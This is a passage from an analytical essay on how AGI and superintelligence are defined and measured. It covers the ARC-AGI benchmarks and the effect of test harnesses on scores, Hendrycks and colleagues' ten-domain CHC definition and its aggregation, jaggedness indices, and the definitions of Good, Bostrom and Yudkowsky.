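*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. The doubt seems reasonable, since an old surgeon who learns slowly may still reason brilliantly about surgery. Chollet does not present his definition as the only valid one.

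### Why the test leaves out language

Chollet thinks that intelligence can only be compared over a shared set of tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted a single scale for every possible mind. He also thinks that, for now, researchers can sensibly test only the tasks that matter to humans. A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar prior knowledge, so he limits his test to knowledge that people seem to be born with. In the psychological theory of Core Knowledge, this covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

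That rules out language, along with arrows and pictures of cats, because people have to learn what these mean. A question in English would partly measure how much English the test taker had seen.

Parsing is still part of what Chollet's approach requires of an AGI. In 2024 he co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that now runs his tests. Its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Understanding sentences is such a skill, so an AGI must be able to learn it without much more practice than people need. As Pinker pointed out, GPT-3 needed far more words than a child does. A model could parse every sentence perfectly and still not meet this definition because it needed too much text to learn how. However, if Chomsky is right that people are born with a grasp of grammar, that grasp counts as a prior,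 and children are less efficient learners than they appear.

### A grid puzzle and a game

Chollet's original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains a red obstacle and part of a diagonal line. In the second grid, the line continues until it hits the obstacle, then bounces off. The test taker then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct.

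People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original private puzzles got 97% and 98% right, and between them solved every one. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes tests with 407 people. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* quotes the paper as saying that every puzzle takes some deliberate thought and that people needed 2.7 minutes on average. So these puzzles are not easy in the way that understanding a sentence is.

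ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, mouse clicks. The games contain no letters or numbers, and they don't rely on colour conventions such as green for "go". The player gets a short prompt to win the game, but no explanation of the rules or of what winning involves.

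ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes several of the games. In one, called cd82, a player has to work out the following:

1. One key rotates a container.
2. Another key dips the container in paint, or pours it.
3. The pattern in the top left corner is a target to copy.
4. To copy it, the player must turn the container the right way before dipping it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified what the rotation key did by its fourth action and observed the paint pouring by its sixth, but it never combined the two observations, and it scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for games from its training, such as the colouring game Flood-It. In another game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting what a click did, but that error ruined its attempt at the second level.

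Someone who cannot parse a sentence might do well at these games. S.A., the patient with severe aphasia, was good at completing patterns of shapes. A small image-processing network that learned which actions would change the picture won a preview contest in 2025. It scored 12.58% on only three hidden games, largely by searching widely for a lucky win.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 counts actions as well as wins. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and an AI needs $a$, its score for that level is

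$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes. Later levels carry more weight. A player who finishes only the first two of six levels can get at most $(1+2)/(1+2+3+4+5+6)$, or 14%, for the game.

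The table shows the main scores on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize does not publish. Most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model receives, what it keeps and what actions it can take.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% | Standard |
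| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider adapter |

GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Smaller models are far behind on the games, even when they do well on the puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

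The latest results are from ARC Prize's annual competition, in which teams submit open-source systems that run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3, announced on 4 December, scored 72.56%. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

### Why the harness mattered so much

The standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action, though the model can still see its past moves and any notes it wrote. In July, the harness also dropped the oldest parts of this record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 Sol had to figure out the game again on every turn.

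The provider adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning between turns and, when the conversation gets too long, condenses the earlier parts instead of deleting them. On the 25 public games, similar settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra therefore did much better with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning but without that memory. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

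TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a remarkable rise from 7.8% in under two months.

ARC Prize originally objected to harnesses designed for its games. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the intelligence in such a result comes from the researchers. The provider adapter has no game-specific knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark.

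ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which supplies all the necessary information. But nobody tested people under comparable conditions, which would make them forget every thought after each key press and rely on their notes. The standard harness is useful for comparing models on equal terms, but the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people.

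### What "humans solve 100%" means

At launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them roughly $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% is not a typical person's score.

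A fairly hard game can pass that test. If only one adult in five could finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten would do so is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62.$$

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of people who tried and finished each of the 25 public games. These five show the range:

| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
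|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across all 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players finished, so most of these games are not easy for a typical adult.

People might have done better with more patience. Players had about 20 minutes per game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six. Players earned $5 for each game they finished, so it could make sense to leave a hard game for an easier one. The figures may also not carry over to the semi-private games, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's own testing policy describes them as harder.

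The human baseline for action counts is also stricter than its name suggests. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took and uses the median. If two people are in the middle, it uses the one who took more actions, so with four finishers the baseline is third place. People who got stuck are excluded, so the baseline describes a typical successful player rather than a typical adult. On the last level of bp35, it comes from only two of the 14 players. Until ARC Prize revised the scoring, the baseline was the second-best player, which made luck matter more.

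In an online post, momom2 called the comparison of a human score of 100% with an AI score of less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. This is partly true, because the human 100% follows from how ARC Prize selects games and sets the baseline. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. That would have been a fairer comparison with the AI's 0.26%, though the gap would still have been enormous. The demanding baseline also makes the later AI scores more impressive, because a system that scores 100% has done better than most of the people ARC Prize tested.

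### Astra's efficiency, and what it leaves out

With the provider adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected an efficiency gap between people and machines to remain even after machines could finish the games.

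Astra's notes show that it invented a shorthand for each game, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of moves. Astra is a language model, and it used something like language to help solve a test designed to exclude language.

Although Astra used fewer actions than people, it cost about $342 per game ($18,817 for 55 games), while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's price will probably fall, and Chollet's definition concerns learning from little experience rather than saving money.

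A more serious problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a player gets during a game. In Chollet's formula, anything useful that Astra had learned beforehand belongs in the denominator too. People arrive with a lifetime of experience, and many have played video games, but a model's training can include far more games than anyone could play. In his 2019 paper, Chollet called for tests that nobody could practise for in advance, with no more training data than a person would need. ARC-AGI-3's test games are private and designed to be unlike the public ones, but this does not limit what a company trains its models on.

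ARC Prize believes training on similar puzzles, deliberate or not, inflated scores on the first two benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's numbering of the colours, even though the prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the numbering. ARC Prize reports no comparable sign in its analysis of Astra.

Astra's result also weakens an argument that ARC Prize made in its April technical report. ARC Prize argued that AI models could reason well only in fields they already knew, whereas people can reason about unfamiliar things, and that this was a main reason the models fell short of AGI. Astra has since learned dozens of unfamiliar games from scratch, unless it had trained on very similar ones.

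### Can a shrinking gap define AGI?

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that people will know AGI has arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize calls the remaining difference between current AI and AGI the "residual gap" and designs each new benchmark to measure it.

This argument is right that an AI lacks the full range of human abilities if it cannot learn something most adults learn easily. A system that regularly misunderstood "The man killed the lion" would fail that standard, because nearly everyone understands the sentence. Accepting a comparative illusion or drawing bad syntax trees would not count against it, since many people would do no better. But ARC-AGI excludes language, so finding a gap in parsing would require another test.

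The other half, that AGI has arrived once the gaps are gone, is weaker. People have repeatedly stopped finding gaps in one format and then found them in another, so failing to find a gap doesn't show that there are none. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version, and he could already point to simple puzzles that it failed. It took about five years for an AI to come close to solving ARC-AGI-1. The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% within 16 months, and Astra had practically solved ARC-AGI-3 after a little over five months. That suggests new gaps are closing faster, though three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend.

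Short tasks also cannot cover everything in ARC Prize's own definition of AGI. People can become nurses or physicists after years of learning, and a 20-minute game cannot test whether a machine could learn those jobs with as little experience. A system might pass every easy test anyone could invent and still lack that ability.

The criterion can also be too strict. It resembles judging a system by its lowest score on any task, except that the tasks come from people looking for failures. One strange weakness could then disqualify a system indefinitely, even if it barely affected anything else. The strictness also depends on what "easy" means. If a task counts as easy when two out of ten players succeed, testers can keep finding gaps long after a machine has matched most adults at everything.

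ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI, although others have. It had said at launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its reasons are that the games have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals, whereas the real world is more complicated and open-ended. These are good reasons not to treat the games as a complete test, but none of them is an example of something easy that Astra fails to do.

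ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself and then uses its improved abilities to do so again, in its next benchmarks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already describes ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. ARC Prize may find versions of these tasks that ordinary people can do in a few minutes, as it did for exploration and planning. If it does not, failing the new benchmark would no longer show that a machine lacks an ability most people have.

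Once every known gap has closed, the residual-gap idea gives no way to tell whether a system is an AGI or the testers have run out of ideas. Chollet's underlying definition still gives an answer in principle, but applying it would require measuring how much a system had to learn, including during training, to acquire each skill.

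## Scoring AI against an educated adult in ten domains

A perfect score on ARC-AGI doesn't show which other abilities a system lacks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, try to avoid this problem by listing the required abilities in advance. They define an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, and they base the list on tests psychologists give people. They score each system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

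The paper's 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence that the list is based on.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers found that scores on some tests are more closely correlated than scores on the rest. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations among many test scores.

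The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines over a century of this work into a three-level hierarchy. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a path, are at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

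Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The table gives each model's points out of ten in each domain.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
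| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list of numbers after adding one | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
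| Speed | Press a key as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |

A system earns most points by passing a fixed mark. For example, it gets the two points for common sense only if it scores above 85% on a test of everyday physics and above 80% on a test of everyday morality. The paper describes tasks and lets evaluators use the best tests available, so two careful evaluators could reach somewhat different totals.

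GPT-5 lost 43 points. Ten were for long-term memory storage, because it could not retain new information from one day to the next. It lost another seven on speed and six each on working memory, retrieval and vision. It earned none of the four retrieval points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as facts. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics but failed many tasks that are easy for people.

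### How much a sentence is worth

The reading and writing domain covers sentence comprehension. It gives one point for understanding single sentences, such as a Winograd sentence about a trophy that "would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too large". It gives another for judging whether a sentence like "I bought an Italian hunting blue little antique beautiful cap" is acceptable English, and a third for writing a sentence with given words. None of the scoring requires drawing syntax trees, which suits a definition based on educated adults rather than linguists.

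The two tests for understanding and judging sentences are not very demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a score above 85% on a large collection of Winograd-style sentences as strong evidence of proficiency, but language models scored above 90% on the original Winograd sentences in 2019, when their grasp of language was still far from an adult's. For acceptability, a system's judgments must have a correlation above 60% with the official answers. If half the sentences were acceptable and the system made both kinds of error equally often, it would reach 60% by getting four out of five sentences right, so a model could misjudge the glarts and every comparative illusion and still pass.

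A system that could not parse sentences would lose far more than these few points, because most of the other tasks are also written in sentences. If it could not work out who did what to whom, it would fail the reading passages, the arithmetic word problems and the logic puzzles about who knows whom.

### Why motor skill is left out

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". CHC theory itself does not exclude them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities, which includes touch, smell, bodily movement and physical coordination. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also uses CHC theory to measure how general a system is, and it includes a domain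 for sensory and motor skills.

The exclusion is reasonable for a definition of cognitive ability, because a person with paralysis can be as intelligent as anyone else. But the definition is slightly inconsistent, since its speed domain includes moving a mouse pointer and its auditory domain includes having a natural-sounding voice.

Leaving out motor skill removes one of the best-known weaknesses of machines, but the rest of the test does not appear to favor them. Half of the points are for memory, vision and hearing, where GPT-5 earned only 18 out of 50.

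### What 2026 models would score

The official scores do not cover newer models. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, also uses the original scores.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but below 100%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compares the newer GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and notes that nobody had directly evaluated some of the abilities involved.

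Newer models would probably score well above 57%, but their success on ARC-AGI is weak evidence of how far above. Hendrycks and colleagues count that kind of puzzle as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points, so a perfect score there would add only three. Most of the points GPT-5 missed were for memory, perception and speed, so a reliable estimate for a 2026 model would need new tests of those abilities.

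### Can nine good scores make up for a zero?

The total is an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system has full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage. Its average is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90.$$

Its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is

$$(100^9 \times 0)^{1/10} = 0.$$

The minimum is also 0. The next table shows what happens as the tenth score rises while the other nine stay at 100.

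| Tenth score | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Using an arithmetic mean assumes that ten points count the same in every domain, so a gain in mathematics can fully make up for an equal loss in memory. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing can make up for a zero. A harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more, and taking the minimum assumes that no strength can make up for any weakness.

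None of these assumptions holds for every use of a system. A program that proves theorems may not need to remember yesterday's conversation, but a personal assistant that forgets it is much less useful, however good its mathematics. The geometric mean also changes sharply near zero. If the other nine scores are 100, raising the tenth from 0 to 1 adds 63 points to the total, and raising it from 1 to 100 adds only 37.

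That oddity affects a published proposal to replace the average. Fourati recommends combining the whole range of rules from the harmonic mean to the ordinary average:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

Here $M_p$ is the generalised mean, in which a lower $p$ gives less credit for uneven scores. GPT-4 gets 7% on this measure and GPT-5 gets 24%. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get between 35% and 40%.

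GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because it scored zero on memory storage. Fourati reports 16% because he replaces zeros with a tiny constant, which keeps the mean above zero. Making that constant a thousand times larger would roughly double the result, to 31%, without any change in GPT-5's abilities. The combined score of 24% also depends on the constant, but less.

Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than the average because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test long-term memory, the ability that lowers GPT-5's combined score most, so the similarity between 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores may well be a coincidence.

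Burnell and colleagues would instead report the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each of their ten faculties, without combining the results into a total. In their view, a system above the human median on all ten can match at least half of the human sample. This amounts to judging a system by its weakest faculty, but it keeps the other nine results visible. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend publishing the full profile, and warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

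The choice of rule affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not which systems qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100%, and every rule gives 100% only when all ten scores are perfect. A system that failed only the trophy sentence would score 99% and would not be an AGI, so this definition requires basic sentence comprehension even though that skill carries almost no weight in the score.

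The same is true of telling which of two notes is higher. The requirement is therefore stricter than the definition's wording suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested skill, and that a college degree doesn't guarantee this. They give no human scores. If typical well-educated adults scored 85%, a system with 90% would outscore them overall and still fall short of AGI. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

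People who claim that AI has already reached this level often make the opposite mistake and require too little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. That claim uses the same comparison group as Hendrycks and colleagues but drops their requirement that AI match such an adult in every domain.

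### Measuring jaggedness

An average also hides how uneven a system's abilities are. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint, propose measuring this directly. They start by measuring how far a model is from the human average on each task, in units of the spread among people:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

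In this formula, $x_i$ is the model's score on task $i$, $\mu_i$ is the human average and $\sigma_i$ is the human standard deviation, which measures how much people differ. They limit each result to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme score cannot dominate. The list of results is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of that list:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})^2}$$

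where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\bar{z}$ is the model's average result.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with a mathematics competition called AIME and the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so its result was 1.99. On the puzzles it got 41% right, against 64.2% for people with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the results:

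$$J = \frac{1.99 - (-1.02)}{2} \approx 1.50$$

Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had results of 2.29 and 0.47, so its index was lower, at 0.91. It did better than its predecessor on both tasks, but improved much more on the puzzles, where its predecessor had been weaker.

The index depends heavily on which people the model is compared with. People who enter AIME are good at mathematics, whereas the puzzle scores come from a broader group. If Morris and colleagues had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary adults in mathematics, its result would probably have reached the limit of 3, and its index would have been about 2. The tests also have ceilings, so a model with perfect scores on both would get 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, giving an index of 0.47 rather than zero. Morris and colleagues intended the example only to show the method, but a serious measurement would have to deal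 with both problems.

This way of scoring penalizes weaknesses in parsing especially heavily because people differ so little in that skill. Suppose people answer 96% of simple questions about who did what correctly, with a standard deviation of three points. A model that gets 84% would score −4, which the limit would raise to −3. The same 12-point gap would barely affect the score for a skill in which people vary more.

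A system equally bad at everything has a jaggedness index of zero, so low jaggedness is not a sign of intelligence. Morris and colleagues therefore propose using the index alongside a system's "floor", the level of ability it maintains across all skills. In their view, AGI depends on how high this floor is, with particular skills rising above it.

### Does a theory of people fit a machine?

The most serious objection to the ten domains is that the broad abilities in CHC theory are patterns in how test scores vary among people, and a machine's scores may form other patterns. When a person does well on a few memory tests, a psychologist can reasonably expect that person to do well on similar ones. That inference may fail for a machine, because its training could have prepared it only for those tests.

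AI scores on different benchmarks do correlate with each other. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats models as if they were people taking an intelligence test. Across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people. An earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66%.

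Krakauer gives several reasons for caution about this apparently strong evidence of general intelligence in machines. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which produces correlations even between unrelated skills. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies work to improve their models' scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac prefer to say the scores reflect achievement, much as school exam scores do.

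AI abilities may be becoming more specialised. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This is weak evidence, because the second figure comes from just four models.

None of this supports the particular division into ten domains. The benchmarks are all text tests, so they cannot show whether hearing or long-term memory varies with the other abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage, which suggests that a model can do very well in one domain while lacking another ability entirely.

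Speed tests are less informative about machines than about people. In people, slow thinking can limit reasoning, so speed is useful evidence about other abilities. A model's speed also depends on the chips and network it runs on, and a faster computer could raise its score without making it better at solving problems. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties for this reason, though they would measure it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues give it the same weight as reasoning.

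Hendrycks and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that CHC theory is the best-tested account of what human intelligence consists of. This is a good defence if AGI means matching an educated adult, because the theory then only has to provide a reasonable list of what such adults can do. A machine can match adults on those abilities whether or not its scores correlate across them as people's do. Burnell and colleagues use human psychology in a similar way, but accept that some parts of it may be irrelevant to machines.

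Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that a system's weakest abilities limit its overall intelligence, as an engine's weakest parts limit its power. This is a stronger claim than their list alone can support. They call the ways AI systems work around missing abilities "capability contortions". For example, a model without long-term memory can reread a huge record of earlier work each time, and a model that invents facts can look facts up instead. In their view, such workarounds create only an illusion of generality.

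Whether rereading can substitute for memory depends on how well it works. Someone with a poor memory who keeps a diary can still tell you what happened last Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rereading will become too expensive and unreliable for tasks that take days or weeks. Researchers can test this by giving systems such tasks. If a system kept passing, the difference between its memory and a person's would be a poor reason to deny that it had the ability.

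## Superintelligence defined as beating humans at nearly everything

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with one well-educated adult. Definitions of superintelligence instead use the cleverest person alive, or large groups of experts, as the comparison. A machine that meets such a high standard ought to be able to read a simple sentence, but only some of the definitions require this.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

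The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", even the cleverest.

Taken literally, Good's definition allows no exceptions. Understanding a sentence is an intellectual activity, so a machine that cannot do it is not ultraintelligent. But the definition also demands something impossible, because nothing can far surpass a person at an activity the person already does perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two careful players always draw. When Dentella and colleagues asked 400 people simple questions about who did what, 51 made no mistakes, so no machine could beat them. Presumably Good meant either that such easy activities don't count or that matching people at them is enough, but he did not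 say which.

Good then argued that the first such machine would set off an "intelligence explosion":

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, until people were far behind.

The argument uses only one of the activities in the definition, which is designing machines. A machine better at this than any engineer could start the explosion even if it was hopeless at chess, poetry and English. The machines that came after it need not share those weaknesses. People have already built machines that parse sentences, so a machine that is better than people at designing machines should be able to build one too.

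Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the argument more carefully. He distinguishes AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human from superintelligence, which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. For simplicity, he assumes that a single measure of intelligence applies to every system. On that assumption, a machine that gets better at design gets better at everything, including parsing. If abilities are uneven, the argument shows only that machines would become extremely good at designing machines and at whatever other skills improve as a result.

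Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would need to use ordinary language very well, or learn to, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends on natural language, or something like it, more than on formal logic.

The point about teaching is practical, since a machine might learn engineering from circuit diagrams and test results but would miss most of what people have written on the subject. The idea about imagination is harder to judge. Patients such as S.A. can find causes and discover rules without being able to parse a sentence, but nobody has tested whether they could do original science.

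Good suggested that a machine might understand speech by using Bayes' theorem to combine how likely a message was beforehand with how well it fits the sounds. Zhang and colleagues explain in much the same way how people come to accept the sentence about athletes in Beijing. A machine built Good's way might accept that sentence too, because it would be making a sensible guess about what the speaker meant.

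### Bostrom's "virtually all domains"

Bostrom's 2014 definition allows more exceptions. In his book *Superintelligence*, he requires an intellect to be far better than people in "virtually all domains of interest", a phrase that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes.

A system that fails at language could still meet this definition, depending on how finely someone divides the domains, and the definition includes no rule for doing so. If language is one domain out of ten, a system without it covers 90% of them, which is hardly "virtually all". If understanding short sentences is one domain out of a thousand, a system that fails at it still covers 99.9%. Aguilera Briones makes a related complaint that performance-based definitions of AGI let people enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after seeing the results.

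Many domains depend on reading, however, so counting domains is misleading. A system that could not tell from a sentence who owed money to whom would do worse than an ordinary lawyer, and if it failed similarly in other fields, it would no longer beat humans in "virtually all" domains. Parsing could remain a small exception only if someone translated every text into another form for the system.

Bostrom's definition therefore excludes a system that cannot parse basic sentences, although the definition never mentions parsing. A system that occasionally accepts a sentence with a missing verb could still qualify, since hardly any other tasks depend on noticing the omission.

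### Yudkowsky and predictable errors

*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) closes the gap that Bostrom leaves by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, grades performance in a domain as optimal, strongly superhuman, weakly superhuman, par-human or subhuman.

The word "optimal" solves the problem with Good's wording. A superintelligence can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, even though it cannot beat a careful player. Similarly, it can get sentences like "The man killed the lion" right every time, even though it cannot understand them better than people do. A system that regularly got such sentences wrong would be subhuman in that domain and so would not qualify as a superintelligence.

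Yudkowsky also thinks a superintelligence's estimates should almost always be *epistemically efficient* relative to people, meaning that no person or group can predict which way they will be wrong. For example, a superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but a person should not be able to predict that its guess will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light. The superintelligence would know that too and would have allowed for it. He compares this to the stock market, where someone without private information cannot reliably predict that Microsoft's shares will rise by 20% in six months.

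Suppose the system estimates a quantity $x$ and gives the answer $\hat{x}$. One way to write the condition is

$$E_{\text{person}}\left[x - \hat{x} \mid \hat{x}\right] = 0$$

where $E_{\text{person}}$ is what a person expects on average, given everything they know and the system's answer. The person may be sure that the answer is wrong, but must have no reason to think it too high rather than too low.

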